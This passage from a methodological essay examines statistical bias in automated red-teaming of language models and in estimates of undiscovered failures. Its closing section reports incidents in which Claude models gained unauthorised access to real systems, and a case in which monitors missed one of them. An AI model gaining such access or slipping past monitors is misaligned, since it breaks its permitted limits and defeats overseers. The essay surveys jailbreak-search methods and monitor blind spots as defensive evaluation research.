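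Rainbow Teaming takes a majority vote over several judgments of each pair of responses, with the order swapped. This removes some of the judge's noise but none of the target's. If the program reuses the stored response to the elite prompt, one lucky response can keep that prompt in its cell for a long time. If the target answers the elite prompt again at each challenge, the prompt is also retested each time. In a separate test on another benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues generated four new responses per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any of the four was harmful. Under that rule, a prompt that works 20% of the time is counted as successful 59% of the time.

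### Variations on a lucky parent

Suppose an attacker model takes a prompt that scored 8 on its only run and writes variations on it. In the earlier example, with a group mean of 3, true severities that vary by 1 point and noise of 2 points, the parent's true severity is about 4. By the breeder's equation, the variations inherit only the real part of the parent's lead over the group mean, so they will average about 4 if they keep all of it. A tester who compares that average with the parent's score of 8 might wrongly conclude that rewording weakened the attack.

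The parent's lucky score then makes real improvements harder to detect. Ten variations, each with a true severity of 4, have only a 21% chance of producing even one score above 8, so the parent keeps the highest score in most campaigns. A variation with a true severity of 6, well above its parent's, has only a 16% chance of beating the parent's recorded 8 on a single run.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". In their loops, a rewritten instruction replaces the current one, the incumbent, only if it scores higher, so any luck in the incumbent's score adds a hidden threshold for every challenger. Their evidence comes from runs that reused the same 16 test items throughout. When a rewrite replaced an incumbent that selection had already favoured, its measured gain was too large by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in their model, which assumes new test items each time. A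 smaller overstatement would be expected if the incumbent's own luck had reduced the measured gain, but the analysis was done after the fact and doesn't isolate the cause.

Lock-in slows the growth of the error but doesn't remove the error that has already built up. In the pre-registered part of the study, the final instruction's score on its 16 selection items exceeded its accuracy on other items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The gap was even wider when Hu and Tang restarted GEPA, a separate program that evolves instructions, from its own best result with 16 validation items. The reported improvement was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

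It is unclear whether lock-in makes a search find less. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new test items for every generation, and the final gain didn't increase. A rule that chose a rewrite on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below plain greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. On this evidence, a red team has little reason to slow its search with confirmation steps, though it still has reason to distrust the final score.

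Applying these results to red-teaming is an inference, because the source of the luck can differ. Hu and Tang's instructions scored too high because the test items happened to suit them, and a rewrite tested on the same items can benefit from some of the same luck. This can also happen when a red team tests every attack template on the same list of harmful requests. But when an attack succeeds because of randomness in the target's response, that luck doesn't carry over to a variation of the attack, since the target generates a new response.

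Judge errors can pass from parent to offspring too. If the parent scored 8 because the judge misreads a phrase in the target's answer, variations that draw out the same phrase will get the same undeserved points. The search will select for this error, so the upward bias grows from one generation to the next.

### Groups drawn around the results

Related prompts tend to be similarly effective at causing failures, so shrinking each prompt's score toward its group's average works well if the groups are sound. But in red-teaming, the groups are often formed during or after the search.

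Shrinkage can overestimate severity when prompts are grouped by their scores, as an extreme case shows. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true severity of 3 and noise of 2 points, and the team sorts them by score into a "severe" half and a "mild" half. The severe half averages 4.6. Its scores vary less than they would from noise alone, so the shrinkage formula treats its prompts as identical and gives each an estimate of 4.6. The team could not tell from the data that all of these estimates are 1.6 points too high.

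Scores have a milder effect on real grouping methods. One of the methods in Shelar and Desell builds each group, or species, around its highest-scoring prompt and admits others whose text is similar enough. It keeps the 25 highest-scoring prompts in a species and moves the rest to an archive. That cut would make the average of the remaining prompts too high, so a team should average every prompt the species ever contained.

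The choice of similarity measure also affects which prompts are grouped together. On the archive of 3,139 prompts, Shelar and Desell compared a measure based on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) with one based on whether a model classifies two prompts as implying each other. They used both with a clustering method that links prompts through chains of neighbours. The share of grouped prompts that were off-topic for their group was 1.7% with embeddings and 80.6% with the implication measure, which put nearly all the grouped prompts into a single group. Shrinking a fraud prompt's estimated severity toward that group's average would mix in data from unrelated attacks. The direction of the resulting error would depend on whether those attacks were more or less severe.

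Zymet and colleagues use similarity in the safer way during the campaign. Their bandit represents each instruction by text embeddings that were fixed beforehand, and it learns from every result which regions of the embedding space work. They then use similarity in the riskier way after the campaign, grouping the successful queries into 14 clusters and identifying nine families of tactics. The clusters describe what the search found, but they can't give a success rate for each theme because they leave out failed attempts.

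### An attacker that reads the whole history

An attacker model that can read the campaign's log won't necessarily satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Options, the condition that an arm's results must not affect the choice among the other arms. For example, the model may try a related idea next if role play works, but something quite different if it fails.

An invented example shows that this alone can reverse the bias. A campaign has three runs and three attack styles. Role play succeeds half the time, slang always succeeds and misspellings never do. The attacker starts with role play, then tries slang if role play worked and misspellings if it failed. In the last run, the attacker repeats the second style if that worked and returns to role play otherwise.

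If role play works on its first run, the attacker never tries it again, and its measured rate is 100%. If it fails, the attacker runs it once more, and its measured rate averages 25%. The average across both cases is 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The campaign satisfies Exploit throughout, so the other condition fails. If the attacker reacted to the log differently, the bias could be downward, so we can't tell the direction of the bias without knowing how the attacker decides.

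Inverse weighting is hard to use for the same reason, because it needs the probability that the attacker would choose each option. A language model assigns a probability to every prompt it writes, but that probability is too small to be useful as a weight. If a prompt has 100 tokens (pieces of text) and each had a 50% chance, the whole prompt had a chance of about one in $10^{30}$. The probability of a whole family of prompts would be usable. A team could estimate it by having the attacker write many prompts from the same log and sorting them into families, without sending them to the target. This requires extra attacker calls in every round, and nobody seems to have tried it.

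In CART, Zhang and colleagues separate the choice of risk category from the writing of the probe. The choice of category can therefore still satisfy the bandit conditions on sampling, and a team can recover the probability of each choice. But the attacker sees recent results, including the judge's reasons, so the probes it writes for a category change as it learns. The category's measured failure rate is then an average over all the versions of the attacker that tested it.

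### Leaving an attack once it works

Many campaigns are designed to find varied attacks and move on from an attack after it succeeds. Rainbow Teaming, for example, directs more effort to low-scoring cells. Sampling this way violates Exploit, the condition that a better result never makes the sampler less likely to pull an arm.

The earlier example, with two candidates that each fail half the time, shows the effect if the third run goes to the lower scorer instead of the higher one. Ties still go to candidate 1.

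| Who gets the third run | Average estimate for each candidate | Average of the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The higher scorer | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |
| The lower scorer | 0.5625 | 0.8125 |

Giving the third run to the lower scorer makes the bias upward instead of downward, by the same amount. It also inflates the reported worst figure more than stopping after two runs would. A candidate that failed on its first run keeps its 100% failure rate, while the other gets a second chance to produce a high score.

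Shin and colleagues' covariance formula gives the same answer, because a higher average now means fewer pulls. But the effect occurs only when instructions are rerun, and a large search may rerun almost none. In the main experiments of Zymet and colleagues, each instruction combined one of 50,500 harmful queries with one of 13,311 tactics, for about 672 million possibilities. The bandit received 500 random instructions in each of 10,000 trials, so a given instruction had less than a 1% chance of ever coming up. Blocking successful instructions hardly biases the scores of individual instructions, because unsuccessful ones are rarely rerun either.

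In their HarmBench test, the attacker instead retried each harmful request until it succeeded or had used 150 attempts. The published figures, 100% for one target and 93.4% for another, are valid as the share of requests that succeeded within 150 attempts. But dividing one success by the number of attempts would overstate the model's failure rate on each request, because of the bias described earlier from stopping at the first failure.

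Shelar and Desell's search also freezes a species, so that its members can no longer be parents, after seven generations in which the species supplied parents but its best score didn't improve. A very lucky score is hard to improve on, so the search may first put more effort into a species because of that score and then freeze it early for the same reason. The frozen species keeps its inflated top score, and the search stops testing related prompts that might have shown how severe the attack really is.

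### Targets that change

A bandit arm's average normally stays the same, but developers update their models, often because of what a red team found. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on prompts that Rainbow Teaming produced, and it then resisted later rounds of the same attack better. Scores from before and after such an update measure two different models. The old score will usually be too high for the new model, or too low if the update weakened some other defence.

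Regression to the mean makes patches look better than they are. Suppose a campaign finds 200 prompts that each caused a failure on their only run, and each has a true failure rate of 50%. If the team patches the model and runs all 200 again, about 100 will pass even if the patch did nothing. To measure the patch's effect, the team has to rerun the prompts on the old model too and compare the new results from both models.

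The judge can change as well. Shelar and Desell scored responses through an address that always points to the provider's latest moderation model, and they note that the provider can replace that model. A team can check for this by having the judge rescore a saved set of old responses at the end of the campaign.

### Failures that happen every time

Some failures hardly vary between runs, so chance has little effect on their estimated rates, and it has no effect when a candidate fails on every run. In the three-run design of Nie and colleagues, candidate 1's estimate is too low by 0.0625 on average when both candidates fail half the time, but by only 0.0025 when candidate 1 fails 99% of the time.

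Shrinkage can correct the score of such a failure too much. Suppose a candidate scored 9 on all four of its runs in a campaign where the group mean is 3, the true variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4. The shrinkage formula lowers its score to 6.0 because it assumes that this candidate is as noisy as the others. Four identical scores suggest that it is less noisy, although a prompt that scores 9 only half the time would still score 9 on all four runs with probability 1/16. Only ten more runs would be needed to distinguish the two cases.

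Setting the temperature to zero can make almost any failure repeat, but it doesn't remove luck from the search. The target gives nearly the same answer each time to the same wording, but may answer a slightly different wording differently. If a campaign tries hundreds of wordings and one works, a rerun will confirm that this exact prompt works at that setting. The rerun doesn't show how often the attack works in general, because the team picked that wording from hundreds for its success. To estimate that rate, the team would need to test new paraphrases.

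### Attack families as arms

Most of these problems disappear if the arms are families of attacks instead of single prompts, and if the team fixes the families before the first result comes in. In Red-Bandit, the clearest example, Ziakas and colleagues took their ten attack styles from Rainbow Teaming's list. The attacker for each style stays the same during the campaign, and only the choice among styles adapts. The ε-greedy and UCB rules meet both of Nie and colleagues' conditions, so the theorem applies as long as the target and the difficulty of the harmful requests stay the same. The measured success rate of a style named in advance will then tend to be too low.

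Grouping prompts into families by style also restores regression to the mean, even if no prompt is rerun. Each pull produces a new prompt in the same style, which is a new measurement of the style's average. If a style had a lucky start, its measured average will therefore fall as the campaign continues to use it.

The winner's curse remains, but it is small enough for the standard corrections to handle. If ten styles all succeed 30% of the time and each gets 100 independent prompts, the highest measured rate will average about 37%. The list of arms is short and fixed, the noise is easy to estimate, and the team can record the selection rule. But the team's claim is narrower, because a rate for role play describes the average role-play prompt from this attacker and doesn't measure how severe the worst one is.

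CART's twelve categories meet the first requirement, a list fixed in advance, but its attacker learns as it goes. A team could keep the learning attacker for discovery and give a frozen copy, with no access to the log, a share of the runs spread evenly over the categories. The frozen runs would give an unbiased rate for each category, but there would be few of them. With a fifth of 1,000 rounds, each category gets about 17 frozen runs, and three failures in 17 are compatible with any true rate from 6% to 41%. Merging the twelve categories into four broader families would give each family about 50 runs, but the answer would be less specific.

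## Estimating failures the search did not find

Fresh runs can show the true severity of the worst failure found, but not the severity of failures the campaign missed. On a fixed list with unbiased scores, the top score is on average at least as high as the true severity of the worst candidate, because it can't be lower than that candidate's own score, which is right on average. This guarantee covers only the list, and a red team tries a tiny share of the prompts that could make a model fail.

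In the earlier campaign that ran 100 candidates 16 times each, the top score averaged 5.8 and the top scorer's true severity averaged 5.2. Suppose those 100 candidates were a random sample from 10,000 prompts that the attacker could have written. The worst of the 10,000 would have an average severity of 6.9. The reported 5.8 is too high for the failure it describes and about a point too low for the worst of the 10,000. Lowering it to 5.2 makes it right for the reported failure but puts it even further below the worst one. Correcting for Berman, Zhang and Zhao's global winner's curse would also give too low a number, because that correction estimates the severity of the worst of the 100 candidates, here 5.5.

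A team that corrects the score of its worst finding still needs a separate estimate of what it missed. Software testers get one by counting the kinds of behaviour that have turned up only once. For language models, researchers have estimated it by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test.

### Kinds of behaviour seen only once

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A week without a crash doesn't prove that the program has no faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this problem like an ecologist's survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the program's behaviour on that input corresponds to the insect's species. The number of species seen only once is the best guide to how much is still missing.

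If $f_1$ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in $n$ tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test brings a new kind is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Twelve such kinds in 1,000 tests give an estimate of 1.2%.

To see why this works, let $p_i$ be the chance that a single test produces kind $i$. The chance that kind $i$ appears exactly once in $n$ tests is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

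$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is also the chance that test $n$ produces a kind that no earlier test produced. Kind $i$ is absent from the first $n-1$ tests with probability $(1-p_i)^{n-1}$ and then appears in test $n$ with probability $p_i$. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common they are, but the tests must be independent and the chances $p_i$ must stay constant.

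Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was about one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million. At AFL's speed, that still meant a new path about every 15 minutes. AFL had found no crashes. A crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the estimated chance that the next input would cause one was no higher than the chance of a new path.

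In red-teaming, an estimate of 1.2% would mean that about 12,000 of a million further queries drawn in the same way would produce kinds of behaviour that did not appear in the test. Most might be harmless, but the estimate doesn't measure severity, and any of them could be worse than the worst failure found.

The estimate can also be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known guarantee that, with probability $1-\gamma$, the error is at most $\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/n}$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points, so under this guarantee an estimate of 1.2% means the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 17%. The usual error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution of kinds.

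A related formula estimates a lower limit for the number of missing kinds as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If 12 kinds appeared once and six appeared twice, at least 12 more are probably missing. We can't get an upper limit from the data, because any number of kinds could be too rare to have shown up.

### What counts as a kind?

Good–Turing estimates require deciding which failures count as the same kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these estimates to deployed machine-learning systems, treats this as a key step. A fuzzer can define kinds by the path an input takes through the code, but a language model has no equally natural unit. If CART's twelve risk categories were the kinds, the estimate would fall to zero once every category had come up twice. Treating every distinct prompt as its own kind would keep the estimate at 100% until the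 attacker repeated a prompt. A useful definition would lie between these, such as a combination of tactic and type of harm, and a team should choose it before looking at the results.

The estimate also depends on the judge. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) points out that guarantees from testing cover only the errors that the checking tool can recognise. If a judge never flags a certain kind of harm, running more tests won't add that harm to the count.

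### Searches that learn

AFL is adaptive. When an input reaches new code, AFL saves the input and makes variations of it, which raises the chance of reaching nearby code. This violates the assumption that the chances $p_i$ stay the same. Just before the six-hour mark in the image-library campaign, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. AFL then reached a new part of the program, and by 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths.

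Böhme nevertheless concluded that the estimates improve with time. Böhme ran ten campaigns on each of six programs and used the estimated total number of paths at 100 hours as the true value. Estimates came within 10% of that value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two, but Böhme warns that the 100-hour estimate could itself be much too low. Böhme expects the estimates to improve because AFL changes its behaviour only when it discovers something, so it settles into a fixed routine as discoveries become rare. An attacker model that reads the campaign's log may never settle, because unsuccessful probes can also change what it tries next.

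Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, however, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive campaigns. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk. The estimates are too low because the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the fuzzer adapts, while the estimate relies on earlier tests, when that chance was lower.

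Estimators built for adaptive campaigns have large errors too. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested three of them on eight programs. One was too low by an average of 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,600. The others were too high by 1.5 and 1.9 orders of magnitude. An overestimate wastes testing time, but an underestimate can lead a team to release an unsafe product.

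Even without adaptation, Good–Turing can be too high when discoveries come in clusters. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, the hundredth run enters a new part of a program and touches about a thousand new pieces of code. Counting each piece separately gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. Counting the runs that contain something seen only once gives 3 out of 100. A red team could have the same problem if one new jailbreak unlocked dozens of harmful topics, and it could fix it by counting attempts instead of topics.

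The direction of the error in red-teaming depends on how the attacker adapts. If the attacker gets better at finding new kinds of failure, the estimate will tend to be too low, as in fuzzing. The estimate can be too high if the program blocks each kind of attack after its first success, as a strict version of Zymet and colleagues' rule would, because no kind can then succeed twice. If such a campaign found 40 kinds in 1,000 tests, the estimated chance of finding another would be 4%, even if only those 40 existed.

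A team can avoid both errors by running a separate batch of tests after the search. A frozen copy of the attacker, like the one suggested for CART, writes, say, 1,000 independent probes. The team then counts the kinds of failure that appear exactly once in the batch and that the search had not already found, and divides by 1,000. This estimates the chance that one more probe from the frozen attacker would reveal an unknown kind of failure. The derivation above still holds, with the sum restricted to kinds the search had not found. A different attacker could still find failures that this one would never reach.

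### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Good–Turing estimates the chance of finding a new kind of failure, but not how bad that failure might be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead forecasts how risky the riskiest query in a large deployment will be. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if every test response was harmless, because a query with a 1% chance of causing harm is riskier than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

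They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Extending the line gives the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ for the riskiest query by the same amount. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast halves it again at each step:

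| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no harmful response, but the forecast is that a million queries would include a prompt that elicits one about a third of the time. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The theory allows several other shapes, so using a straight line is an assumption.

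Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The overestimate tends to grow the further the method extrapolates.

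They also tried using the forecasts to decide which of two attacker models should get a red team's budget. This identified the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Noisy scores inflate the forecast

The forecast depends entirely on the ten highest scores, so it is exposed to the winner's curse. Jones and colleagues avoided most of it in their main tests by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model, without sampling. A team that wants the probability of any harmful response usually has to sample responses and count the harmful ones.

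Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the team samples 100 responses to each. By luck, about 18 queries will produce four or more harmful responses, and three or four of those will produce at least five. The ten highest measured rates will therefore mostly be 4% or 5%. A line fitted to them typically forecasts about 10% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. That is ten times the true figure, and roughly double the error already in the measured rates.

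Fresh responses to the ten selected queries would bring their rates back to about 1% and flatten the forecast. But if the queries' true failure rates differ, the selection will have missed some of the ten riskiest, and a forecast based on the fresh rates will be too low. Taking more samples from every query reduces both errors. To save money, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, but chance results in the early samples would then influence which queries are kept.

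Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the target's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, then sample from the altered model. Each harmful response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. As with inverse weighting, the estimate is unbiased. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and they used such estimates to predict the worst-case risk on new queries. The method needs access to the model's internals. Choosing the ten highest estimates would still favour those that are too high by chance, but smaller errors reduce this bias.

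Systematic errors by the judge would remain. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests and scored them with a StrongREJECT judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one response judged harmful rose from 1.6% with one response each to 74.0% with 10,000. Some of those requests could have been counted only because of false flags. Most of the StrongREJECT flags checked in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were false. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 will flag at least one response to 63% of the requests that the model always handles safely.

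Even when every probability is exact, the forecast depends on which queries were sampled, because another sample would have had a different top ten. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this usually pushes the forecast up. The standard method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average closer to a one-in-1,780 score. The fitted line therefore rises too quickly, which would help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. A different rule for assigning a rarity to each score can remove this average bias, but not the random error in each forecast.

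### Rare kinds of query make it too low

The forecast can also be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million queries and makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request. A test of a million queries would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line would describe only the ordinary prompts, and no formula can correct it if the model's behaviour on those reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones.

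Such errors occur on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Such training could help a developer before release, but a red team has to evaluate the model it is given.

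An adaptive campaign's log is a poor basis for these forecasts. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries don't adapt. An attacker model is designed to produce dangerous prompts, so the log overrepresents them. If a type of prompt makes up a third of the log but only one in 10,000 real queries, a line fitted to the log will greatly overstate the risk from ordinary users. It could still understate the risk from determined attackers, who also learn from their results. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts make 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. To forecast failures in deployment, a team therefore needs a separate sample of realistic queries.

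### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had a related problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It started with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and the search led to the three incidents it disclosed on July 30. In August, while assembling records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

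The fourth incident was not among the 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it. A Good–Turing estimate from those transcripts would not have accounted for it either, because the method assumes that unseen cases come from the same source as the seen ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

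This is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain many more incidents of this type, but weaker evidence that they contain none. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about those four when it widened the search. The reviewer could also consistently miss some kinds of incident. In a separate test, Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's written reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The wider search did find that incident, but a similar error could have caused it to miss others.

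The search can't rule out severe failures of other types. The initial scan set aside about 98% of the transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access, so Claude never reviewed them for deception or sabotage that didn't need a connection.

Dividing the number of incidents found by the number of transcripts searched also doesn't give the model's failure rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and that other gaps probably remain. The search also didn't cover tests by other organisations, such as the UK AISI evaluation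 described earlier.
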